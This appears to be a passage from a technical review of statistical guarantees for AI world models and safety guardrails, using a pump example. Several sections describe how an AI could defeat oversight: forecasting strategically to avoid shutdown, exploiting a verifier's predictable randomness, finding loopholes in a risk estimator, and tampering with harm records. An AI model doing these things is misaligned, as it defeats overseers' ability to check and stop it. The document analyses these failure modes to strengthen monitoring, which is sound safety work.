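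An alarm also does not show that the alternative is right. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads about 63% of the time and compared two wrong hypotheses, 50% and 75%. They chose 63% so that the data would favour neither hypothesis in the long run. The score against the 50% hypothesis rose to 7 × 10^15, later fell to around 10^(−15), and finished at 2.2. A statistician who assumed that one of the two hypotheses was true would have been practically certain of each at different times. Shafer and colleagues conclude that a high score justifies rejecting a hypothesis, but justifies accepting its rival only if one knows that the model containing both is correct.

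### Changes that come late

These delays assume that the wear begins when the engineer starts keeping score. If the pump is healthy at first, the bet on 5% loses, and the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.025 a day on average, or about 90 over ten years. If the seal then begins to wear, the score takes about six years just to return to 1.

One remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that the delay no longer depends on how long the pump was healthy. CUSUM, a procedure that E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, uses this idea. But a false alarm can occur after every reset, so a CUSUM chart is certain to raise one eventually, and its guarantee covers only the average time until it does.

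Another remedy is to divide the initial dollar into a separate stake for every starting day. Each stake stays in cash until its day, then goes on the bet. Ville's bound still applies, because the stakes add up to one dollar. But each stake is small. If the stake for day s shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s, the stake for the day after ten years in which the model fits is about three millionths of a dollar. Making up for that takes around 310 days, which is still far less than six years.

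*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses this principle to monitor machine-learning systems, for which no program supplies the probabilities. The method reduces each input to one number, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and ranks that number within a fixed reference set from normal operation. If nothing has changed, the ranks should average about one half. The method divides its money between cash, a bet that ranks will run high and a bet that they will run low, and it starts a new betting strategy at every step. Because a finite reference set only approximates normal conditions, the method also deducts a small amount from each bet, large enough to cover the likely error.

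They compared this monitor with an existing betting monitor that has no restarts. In simulated data with a sharp change, the older monitor's median delay was 24 observations when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the late case, the new monitor caught 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the older one needed 245. They also tested the monitors on an image classifier, switching from clean to corrupted photographs after 8,000 images. With 1,000 reference images, the new monitor's median delay was 51 images, against 245 for the older one. Both monitors kept false alarms below 5%. The older one was faster only when the corruption began early, after 125 images, which was during or soon after the initial period in which its designers had set it not to bet.

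These are benchmark results on abrupt or steadily growing changes. The theory assumes that the new conditions stay fixed, and a monitor can't detect a change that leaves the number it tracks unaffected. The margin allowed for error in the reference sample also hides small changes. With 1,000 reference observations and a standard 95% error band, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so a shift of the average rank from 50% to 54% could go unnoticed indefinitely. A probabilistic program doesn't need this margin, because it supplies its own forecast distribution, and the engineer can test the program itself by ranking each observation within that distribution.

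Liu and colleagues also prove that if a monitor must keep the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm below a fixed level, its worst-case delay grows at least logarithmically with how long conditions were normal, even if both the old and the new conditions are known. An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can avoid that growth by using CUSUM. For a safety system that hands over to a trustworthy backup when the alarm sounds, the choice should depend on how bad an unnecessary handover would be.

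Some changes are also harmless. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm at harmful ones. After an alarm, it determines whether outcomes now depend on inputs in a different way or the inputs are unlike anything in the earlier data. ARIA has also adopted run-time monitoring as a goal. *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis (Ammann, revised May 2026), lists checking whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, as an additional layer of defence.

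### Failures too rare to observe

No monitor can learn much about an event that hardly ever happens. To show with 95% confidence, from a clean record alone, that a pump's daily failure probability is below one in a million, an engineer needs n failure-free days with

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≈ 3 million, or about 8,200 years. A thousand pumps on test would reduce this to eight years, if they are alike and fail independently. Nor would a betting score give an early warning. If the true probability were one in 100,000, ten times the claimed figure, the score would take an average of at least 580 years to reach 20.

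Engineers who claim such low probabilities rely on the structure of the system. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in 1,000. About 3,000 clean days are enough to support each figure, and multiplying them gives a probability of one in a million. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a flood that disables both comes on one day in 100,000, the probability of disaster is eleven times as high. The chance of seeing such a flood in 3,000 days is 3%, so the data that support the two component figures barely test the assumption of independence.

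The same arithmetic applies to ε, Dalrymple and colleagues' probability per step that the world model is wrong. Direct evidence for an ε of 0.1% a day requires about 3,000 days without a model error, and someone must be able to recognise such errors. The evidence applies to the future only if the error rate stays the same.

### Confidence in a wrong model

Collecting more data usually makes a posterior narrower, whether or not the model is right. Suppose the engineer allows only two failure rates, 1% and 5%, and the true rate is 2%. The data will tend to favour 1%, because it is closer to the truth in KL divergence. The natural log of the odds in its favour grows by only about 0.008 a day on average, but after 10,000 days the odds are typically around 10^35 to 1, give or take ten orders of magnitude. The engineer would then put the chance of a failure within 30 days at 26%, when it is really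 45%.

Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. Jewson summarises it and later work as showing that, under suitable conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence to the true process. Jewson also points out that more data generally do not correct a bad model, although they do reduce the influence of a bad prior.

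The closest value may not describe any situation that occurs. For example, a pump might spend long stretches with a good seal, failing on 0.1% of days, and equally long stretches with a worn one, failing on 5%. The best constant value of p is the average, 2.55%. After 10,000 days, the posterior puts p between 2.2% and 2.9% with 95% probability, though the true daily rate is never in that range. The program gives the pump about a 46% chance of surviving the next 30 days, but the true chance is 97% with a good seal and 21% with a worn one.

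Sometimes the posterior does not settle on the best available description. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) fitted ordinary linear regressions that assumed equal noise everywhere to data whose noise varied from point to point. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards ever more complicated models. The paper also shows that the standard theorems on misspecified models do not cover this regression. Wrongly assuming equal noise is a common and apparently minor error, so the result is troubling for anyone who expects a large amount of data to compensate for a small modelling error.

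Their remedy was to raise the likelihood to a power w, the *learning rate*:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w below 1, each observation counts for less, and the result is called a *tempered* posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen choose w from the data with a method called SafeBayes, and they call its results on the same regressions encouraging. For the pump with 100 clean days, setting w to 1/2 has the same effect as counting only 50 of them, which lowers the estimated chance of 30 more clean days from 77% to 63%.

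Miller and Dunson proposed the *coarsened* posterior in 2018. It assumes that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. A common approximation is a tempered posterior with w = α/(α + n) for n observations, which makes the data count for no more than about α observations, however large n becomes. An engineer who considers the constant-p model only roughly correct might set α to 500, and the posterior would never become narrower than one based on 500 days of data.

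These methods reduce overconfidence, and in the regression example they also improve the estimate, but they do not add possibilities that the model leaves out. For the pump with alternating seals, a fixed w of 1/2 widens the 95% range after 10,000 days to about 2.1% to 3.0%, and coarsening with α = 500 widens it to about 1.2% to 3.9%. Neither range includes 0.1% or 5%. A program that allowed for two states of the seal would solve the problem, but someone has to think of including them. According to Jewson, a single learning rate can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once, and even very complex models may be misspecified.

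For an AI system that acts on its model, the relevant guarantee would limit the harm the system does while none of its hypotheses is true. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a version of this problem among the questions for which AISI knows of no prior work. The problem is to find an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks over time, even though some mistakes are irreversible and the true environment may not be among the hypotheses.

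### Passing a test without knowledge

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody chooses forecasts in order to pass the test. A self-interested expert might do so, and so might an AI system rewarded for supplying models that pass. If the operator switches the pump off only when the forecast exceeds 3%, an informed expert who wants it to keep running can forecast 3% every day, remain perfectly calibrated, and never trigger a shutdown. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses how much such an expert can gain in general. It finds that the calibration test restricts which forecasts the expert can issue in the long run but still lets them forecast strategically.

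An expert who knows nothing can also pass. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration whatever the weather does, without knowing any meteorology. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after its first version.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it rains, possibly at random and with full knowledge of the past:

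1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. She could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to one of N evenly spaced values, and announce it. By the law of large numbers, her forecasts would be nearly calibrated.
2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply.
3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which players may randomise. It implies that if there is a good reply to every strategy, including every random one, then a single random strategy does equally well against all of them.

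The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one point.

The forecaster has to randomize. If the rainmaker could predict each forecast exactly, he could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomizing prevents this as long as the rainmaker has to choose the weather before seeing that day's random draw. Guarantees that hold for every sequence of inputs often depend on the same condition.

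Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that calibration shares this weakness with every test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of periods and is unlikely to reject the true probabilities. The proof again starts from a forecaster who knows the process, reports it honestly and passes with a probability of, say, 95%. A minimax theorem then implies that some random strategy passes with practically the same probability on every possible sequence. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a version of the proof only a few lines long.

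An intuitive reason is that a test must be fair to every theory, so it can reject a theory only on a set of records to which the theory assigns low probability. An ignorant expert can choose at random among many theories, selected so that any given record leads the test to reject only a few of them. The betting score for the pump has the same weakness if an expert supplies the daily probabilities and the engineer stops after 100 days. It is still a good test of a program whose author wasn't trying to beat it.

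Shmaya extended the result in 2008 from tests with a fixed deadline to practically every test that compares forecasts with outcomes, including tests that run forever. The strategic forecasts do have whatever property the test measures, which may be all that a user wants. But Olszewski and Sandroni pointed out in 2009 that such forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities and lack other, untested properties. A tester can't learn from a pass whether the expert knows anything.

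### Making ignorance harder to hide

The theorems assume, among other things, that the tester examines only one expert. A tester can try to get around this by comparing two. Suppose one of them reports the true probabilities. The probability that the other expert's forecasts gave to the data, divided by the probability that the truthful forecasts gave, is a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the other expert has at most a 5% chance of ever getting ahead by a factor of 20, whatever strategy they use. If their forecasts keep differing substantially from the truth, they fall steadily further behind. But if neither expert is informed, the tester learns only which one did less badly, as with the coin that was neither 50% nor 75%.

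The tester can also restrict which theories are admissible. Suppose experts must announce a single constant failure rate, and the tester rejects it if the observed frequency after about 9,600 days differs from it by more than one percentage point. An expert who knows the true constant rate passes with a probability of at least about 95%. An ignorant expert has to choose a rate at random. The possible rates can be divided into 50 ranges, each two percentage points wide, and at least one range has at most a 2% chance of containing the expert's choice. If the observed frequency falls in the middle of that range, the expert almost certainly fails.

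The minimax argument fails here because it needs an honest reply to every random strategy of nature. If nature first tosses a coin to choose between rates of 1% and 5%, the honest theory is a mixture of the two, which the rules do not allow the expert to announce. However, the restriction has to be true of the world. An expert who knows that the pump will wear out can't say so under these rules, so the same restriction that gives the test its power makes every admissible theory misspecified if the pump wears.

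Faking a test may also take more computation than an ignorant expert can manage. The minimax theorem proves that a strategy exists without showing how to find it, and a test over 100 days involves 2^100 possible records. There are fast ways to fake calibration, but other tests can be much harder to fake. Suppose the test fails any forecaster who sees a large number, followed digit by digit by its two prime factors, without having predicted those digits. This test hardly ever rejects a true theory. If the theory makes such sequences likely, it also predicts the digits, since the number determines them, and under other true theories such sequences are extremely unlikely. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant expert would have to factor large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. An expert with enough computing power could still fake the test, and the test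 is irrelevant to a pump whose data contain no such puzzles.

Finally, the tester can demand the complete theory in advance, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that some tests can't be passed by ignorant experts, but that these tests must use such conditional predictions. Their 2009 paper constructs one explicitly. Whatever random strategy an ignorant expert uses, the expert is certain to fail this test on some sequences. These are most sequences in a topological sense, but they are not necessarily probable. If the tester considers only a finite list of processes possible, an ignorant expert can still choose a strategy that is unlikely to fail under any of them.

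A probabilistic program makes this last approach practical because its code determines its predictions for every possible history. An inspector can run the pump program on an invented record, such as fifty days without a failure followed by ten failures in a row, and find that it gives only about an 18% chance of failure the next day. Anyone who knows about pumps would object to that figure without waiting for a real pump to fail ten times.

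## Theory: which guarantees survive when an adversary chooses the inputs

An inspector or attacker who can run the pump program on invented records can search for its worst predictions. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who knows a bad input can cause one every time. An attacker who doesn't know one can try a million random inputs on a private copy. He has a 63% chance of finding a bad input, which he can then use repeatedly on the real system.

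A guarantee for random inputs may fail when an adversary chooses the inputs, whereas a guarantee for every input holds in both cases. AISI's research agenda warns that average-case safety arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a backdoor in an AI model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, so more testing would not help.

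### What the adversary sees

A modeller can represent an attacker by a nondeterministic choice. In this program, an adversary tries to guess a coin flip:

```
x = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))   # a fair coin
y = choose(0, 1)             # the adversary's guess
return x == y
```

If the adversary sees the coin before guessing, he can choose a separate guess for each outcome, so he can make the program return "true" with any probability from 0 to 1. If the first two lines of the program are swapped, he has to guess before the flip. He must then use the same guess for both outcomes, and the probability is exactly 1/2 whatever he guesses. Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) prove both results in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, using a set of formal rules for such programs.

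Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed the best-known theory of programs that mix probabilistic and nondeterministic choice, around a small language called pGCL. Its nondeterminism is "demonic", meaning that the analysis assumes the worst outcome. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020) explains that a demonic choice can depend on the result of an earlier coin flip, which is reasonable because the flip has already happened.

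But an attacker often can't see everything that has happened. In *Models for Probabilistic Programs with an Adversary*, Rand and Zdancewic (2016) identify eight ways to define such programs, which differ in what information the adversary has. They mention a test from complexity theory that depends on a hidden coin. A powerful but untrusted prover claims that two networks differ in more than their labels. The checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is false, the prover can only guess, so he has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. If he can see the coin, he passes every time.

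An *oblivious* adversary must fix all its choices before any random draw, while an *adaptive* one sees each draw as it happens. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a computer that keeps one of two memory pages at hand. Whenever someone requests the other page, the computer has to fetch it and then chooses at random which page to keep. An adaptive adversary can force a fetch at every request, but an oblivious one forces n fetches in a row with probability 1/2^n.

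An adversary's choices can depend on random draws even if he never sees them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the adversary writes down his choices in advance as a list, "1, then 0", and the program takes the next entry whenever it needs one. The program flips a coin and, if it shows 0, uses up the first entry on an unimportant choice. The choice that matters comes next, and it always equals the coin because it gets the second entry, 0, if the coin showed 0 and the first entry, 1, if the coin showed 1. A saboteur who can't read a controller's random numbers might similarly learn them from how many steps the controller takes.

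The same issue affects a verifier that estimates probabilities by simulation. An estimate from 18,400 runs is within one percentage point with 95% confidence only for a plan fixed before the runs. If an AI planner can predict the verifier's random numbers, it can search for a plan that gets a misleading estimate. Drawing fresh numbers after the planner submits its plan prevents this, and so does a larger sample. With about 176,000 runs per plan, the chance that even one of a billion possible plans has an estimate off by more than a percentage point is at most one in a million. This takes less than ten times as much computation per plan, and it protects against the planner's search provided that the model itself is right.

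### Bounds over sets of models

When a model gives a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones, a verifier can calculate the worst result over that set. If the pump fails with probability 1% a day, its chance of surviving 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. If a saboteur may set the daily probability anywhere up to 5%, the guaranteed chance of survival falls to 0.95^30, or about 0.21.

The usual framework for systems that make decisions is the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the current state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the probabilities are known only to lie in a set of possible values, and policies are compared by their worst case over that set. If the set is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each probability, the process is called an *interval* Markov decision process. *Imprecise Probabilistic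 Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal. If each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the robot arrives after two moves with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

An opponent might fix the unknown probabilities once or change them at every step. This makes no difference for the pump, because 5% every day is the worst choice either way. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, reports a theorem that it also makes no difference for reward maximisation whenever the opponent can choose separately for every combination of state and action. Sets of probabilities that allow this are called *rectangular*, and they let the verifier work backwards one step at a time, taking the worst case at each. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision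 Processes* (2024), rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which this calculation is valid, if the term also covers sets that allow separate choices for each state but not for each action.

This is a problem because real attackers often have limited resources. If the saboteur can raise the failure probability to 5% on only three of the 30 days, the pump survives with probability at least 0.99^27 × 0.95^3, or about 0.65. A rectangular set over the pump's ordinary states can't represent the limit of three, so it gives a lower bound of only 0.21. In this case the modeller can include the number of remaining attacks in the state, which makes the step-by-step calculation possible again but enlarges the model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, covers several kinds of non-rectangular set, including one called "lightning does not strike twice".

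A modeller must also say which unknowns are the same unknown. Suppose that an engineer flips a fair coin each morning to decide between high and low pressure. The seal is one of two types, and nobody knows which. Type A fails at high pressure and type B at low pressure. If q is the unknown probability of type A, the probability of a failure is

½ q + ½ (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. If a saboteur can swap the seal after seeing the coin, each pressure has its own unknown, and the probability of a failure can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that the standard way of combining probability with nondeterminism allows for the saboteur even when there is only one seal. In their language, the programmer gives each unknown a name, and two choices with the same name share one unknown. They prove that this gives tighter bounds.

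Their 2026 paper implements the idea in software, using decision diagrams like those of Dice. An exact answer for k unknowns requires 2^k passes through the diagram, one for each combination of extreme values. That is 16 passes for a robot with four unknowns, but about a billion for a pump with a separate unknown on each of 30 days. A single pass with intervals in place of numbers always gives safe bounds, but they can be too wide. For the seal, the interval calculation treats q and 1 − q as separate numbers between 0 and 1, so it returns "between 0 and 1" when the answer is exactly ½.

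Liell-Cock and Staton also use gradient descent to search for the worst case, which is faster than checking every combination but can miss it. In their example, a robot crosses a road in two moves, each of which takes it forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. They report a worst average score of 4.5, which can't be right for the program as printed. If each move succeeds with probability 0.5 and the robot never goes backwards, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5, so its average score is −2.5. A verifier needs a bound that is guaranteed to be no higher than the true worst score, and a search that stops early doesn't provide one.

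*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this approach to agents that learn. Each hypothesis of an ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible history. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it might put the failure rate at no more than 1% a day under normal loads and leave everything else open. The agent prefers the policy with the best worst case across that set. A hypothesis can therefore be true without being complete, which matters because nobody will write a complete model of a city or an opponent. But the agent can rely only on regularities its hypotheses contain. AISI's list of research problems includes whether infra-Bayesian learners can be proved to reach a near-equilibrium when they repeatedly face changing opponents.

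All these methods give weaker guarantees as the set grows. If the specification allows at most a 10% chance of failure before the next inspection, a pump with a 1% daily chance of failure can run for ten days. If the daily chance may be as high as 5%, the pump can run for only two days, so the operator needs five times as many inspections. If it may be higher than 10%, even one day is too long.

The engineer can't use the hundred clean days to decide how wide to make the set, but a physical limit can help. If a relief valve caps the load, and the engineer has good reason to think that failure only becomes more likely as the load rises, then testing at the cap bounds the probability of failure at every load the saboteur can choose. The guarantee now depends on the valve and on that physical assumption, but not on what the saboteur wants.

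### A model that is sometimes wrong

A robust bound requires the truth to lie inside the set. For a world model that may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues give (1 − ε)^n as a lower bound on the probability that the policy meets its specification over n steps. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that bound is only about 0.37. They present the formula in a footnote as a very simple example, but the argument is worth examining because much of the framework's connection to reality depends on ε.

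The chance of n steps without an error is at least (1 − ε)^n if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given everything that has happened so far. The errors don't have to be independent. An overall error rate is not enough, however. Suppose a seal is certain to fail on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely, and the model omits this. The chance of an error on any given day is 0.001, but the chance of 1,000 days without one is zero, not the 0.37 that the formula gives. If ε is only an overall rate, the lower bound that holds in general is 1 − nε. Over 30 days both formulas give about 97%, so the difference matters mainly over long periods.

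The errors also add to the risk the specification allows. The verifier accepted the 11-day plan for the pump at a 9.8% chance of failure. If ε is 0.1% a day, the true chance could be as high as 10.9%, which is over the 10% limit. The longest plan that still qualifies is nine days.

These repairs fix the arithmetic, but an adversary causes a more serious problem because he can change ε. Suppose the model leaves out the one load in a thousand at which the pump always fails. While loads arrive at random, ε is 0.001, but a saboteur who chooses the load can pick that one every time, which raises ε to 1 and reduces the guaranteed probability to zero.

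The AI system under test can have the same effect without any hostile intent. Suppose one plan in a thousand looks excellent only because the model is wrong about it. A planner that examines 10,000 plans will find at least one of these with probability 99.995%. Since it picks the plan that looks best, it will probably pick one of them, so the error rate for the chosen plan is close to 1 even though the rate for all plans is 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this mechanism, known as Goodhart's law, for safety specifications, which can stop matching people's intentions once a powerful system optimises for them. It also applies to world models.

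So ε has to be the highest error rate in any situation that an adversary or planner could bring about, and random testing does not measure that. Dalrymple and colleagues partly allow for this, since their definition requires world models to conservatively over-approximate all relevant effects where feasible. If the set of models contains the truth in every reachable situation, ε is zero. But the modeller has to make the set wide enough to do this, which makes it less useful.

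### Letting the most worried theory decide

Bayesian inference can narrow the set as evidence comes in. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which theory is correct, the safe course is to act on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives. Since the evidence makes some theories much less plausible than others, the problem is to decide which members should still be able to block an action.

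Suppose the engineer has four theories of the pump, each with a constant failure rate and a prior probability of 25%. After 100 clean days, the probabilities are as follows.

| Daily failure rate | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 70.9% |
| 1% | 25% | 28.7% |
| 5% | 25% | 0.46% |
| 20% | 25% | under 0.0000001% |

Averaging over the posterior gives a 0.38% chance of a failure tomorrow. That may be far too low if one of the less likely theories is correct.

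When the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Here that is the theory with a 1% failure rate. They prove that after enough observations the true probability of harm never exceeds the chosen theory's prediction, because the posterior settles on the true theory. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell when the guarantee begins. It also doesn't cover an adversary's inputs, because they are not independent draws.

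Their other bounds do not need independence. If one of the theories is true, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average. The argument that limits a gambler's winnings in a fair game then implies that the true theory's posterior probability has at most a chance δ of *ever* falling below δ times its prior. With δ at 5% and a prior of 25%, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever falls below 1.25%.

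The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this group. The highest estimate of harm in the group is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. For the pump, a 95% guarantee requires α just under 1.25%, which leaves only the theories with rates of 0.1% and 1%, so the bound for tomorrow is 1%. A 99% guarantee requires α under 0.25%, which also keeps the theory with a 5% rate and raises the bound to 5%. Bengio and colleagues also give a cruder bound that requires no ranking, but for the pump it is 23% even at 95% confidence.

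The ranked bound suits an adversarial setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at all times and for all proposed actions together, so an agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates. When there is little evidence about an action, the guardrail errs toward blocking it. Suppose that 1,000 loads have never occurred and that, for each one, a theory predicts that the pump fails at that load and no other. Clean days at ordinary loads can't distinguish between these theories, so they all remain in the group, and the guardrail blocks all 1,000 untried loads, including the saboteur's and 999 harmless ones.

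Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in an experiment with a simulated gambling machine. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs depended on an unknown string of ten binary digits, and the machine exploded if a payoff was too high. Each of the 1,024 strings had the same prior, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior.

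All the bounds assume that the prior gives the true theory some weight. None of the four theories above includes a seal that wears out, so the guarantee does not apply to a pump with such a seal. When an opponent chooses the inputs, the true theory must also describe how the opponent behaves, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy. If the true theory is missing, the posterior at best concentrates on the theories closest to it, as with other misspecified models. Those theories can be wrong about harm, especially if harm is rare and contributes little to the fit.

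An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone *records* harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the data can't separate them. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the group until the recording fails. If tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the evidence would start to wrongly favour the theory about recorded harm.

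The theorems assume exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for realistic models. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks instead, and they ask how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. This is the same problem as with the planner, because even if the estimator is accurate for nearly all actions, the agent can still find the ones for which it isn't.

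### A bound for every sequence

*Conformal prediction* does not require a true theory. It uses any forecaster's predictions to produce ranges that contain the outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In a simple version for the pump's daily water flow, the engineer finds the margin that 90% of past forecast errors stayed within and places it on either side of today's forecast. The 90% guarantee requires the days to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Wear and sabotage both violate that condition.

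Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the margin after every outcome. Let α be the target rate of misses (a different quantity from the guardrail's α) and α_t the rate that the engineer uses to set the range on day t. After each day she updates it:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and Gibbs and Candès's step of 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

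If α_t falls below 0, the method gives a range that includes every possible outcome, so the next day can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and the next day has to be one. So α_t never strays more than γ outside the interval from 0 to 1. Since the updates add up to the total change in α_t, the average miss rate over T days must be close to the target:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γT)

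For the values above, and a starting rate α₁ of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. That guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 days, or about 50 years.

This argument uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary sees each range before choosing the outcome. The ignorant forecaster who passes every calibration test has to randomise to achieve something similar, but adaptive conformal inference doesn't, because it can always fall back on the range that includes everything. An adversary who picks an outcome outside the range whenever one exists causes 23 misses in a row at the start. After that, about nine ranges in ten include every possible outcome, so the average miss rate satisfies the bound but the forecasts are useless.

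The method works better when nobody is trying to defeat it. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90% coverage. They show results for four stocks on which a version without the correction clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage with the adaptive ranges stayed near 90% over rolling two-year periods for all four, and Gibbs and Candès report good performance on the others.

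*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. This matters for safety because the bound limits the number of misses but not their timing. It allows up to 281 misses in the first 1,000 days, and a saboteur can time them for days when the town is fighting a fire. An operator can use such ranges to decide how much spare water to hold, since later days can make up for one day's shortage, but the ranges don't protect against a failure that can happen only once.

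## Measurements: how large a model current systems can handle

In *Etalumis*, Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019) ran inference over about 25,000 unknowns in a realistic scientific simulator. They called it the largest run of its kind. In *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) handled about a million unknowns with GenJAX, their new language for running probabilistic programs on graphics processors (GPUs), but each unknown was a yes-or-no value that interacted only with nearby ones.

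| Model | Unknowns | Hardware | Running time | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle decay, step-by-step sampling (Baydin and colleagues) | about 25,000 | 1 supercomputer node | 115 hours | Two independent runs agreed |
| Particle decay, trained proposals (Baydin and colleagues) | about 25,000 | 24 nodes | 30 minutes, after training | Close match to the slower method on selected quantities |
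| Earlier state of a Game of Life board (Becker and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | 1 graphics card | 2.8 seconds | Inferred board leads to 93% of the observed cells |
| Robot's position on a known map (Becker and colleagues) | a position at each time step | 1 graphics card | 2.4 milliseconds | More accurate than two slower methods |

### A particle-physics simulator

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use Sherpa, a simulator with nearly a million lines of code. Baydin and colleagues redirected its calls to the random-number generator instead of rewriting Sherpa in a probabilistic language. Whenever Sherpa needs a random number, their software supplies one and records where in the code the request came from. Each run becomes a list of labelled random choices, and inference means finding the choices that could have produced a given detector image. The 25,000 figure is the number of distinct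 choices that came up over many runs, and any single run makes only some of them.

Earlier projects used more data but simpler models. Baydin and colleagues mention analyses of 1.6 billion genetic measurements and 1.7 million taxi journeys, and point out that the models in such work had few unknowns.

The slower method was *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). It starts from one complete run and repeatedly proposes a change to the random choices, accepting or rejecting each change so that, in the long run, it visits each possibility in proportion to its posterior probability. The chain needed about a million runs of Sherpa to find the right region, then about 100,000 more for each effectively independent sample. The 7.68 million runs, which took 115 hours, therefore gave at most about 77 such samples, enough to estimate an average but not the probability of a rare event.

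The faster method was amortised inference, with proposals from a trained neural network. Baydin and colleagues report a 230-fold speed-up, from 115 hours to 30 minutes. However, the faster run used 24 nodes instead of one, so computing fell only from 115 node-hours to 12. The comparison also leaves out training. At the reported average speed, twelve passes over the 15 million training runs would take about 1.8 hours on 1,024 nodes, or roughly 1,800 node-hours. The computing saved would exceed that used for training after about 20 observations, which is very few for a collider that produces millions of collisions a second. But engineers who kept revising a world model to follow a changing world would have to retrain the network after each substantial revision.

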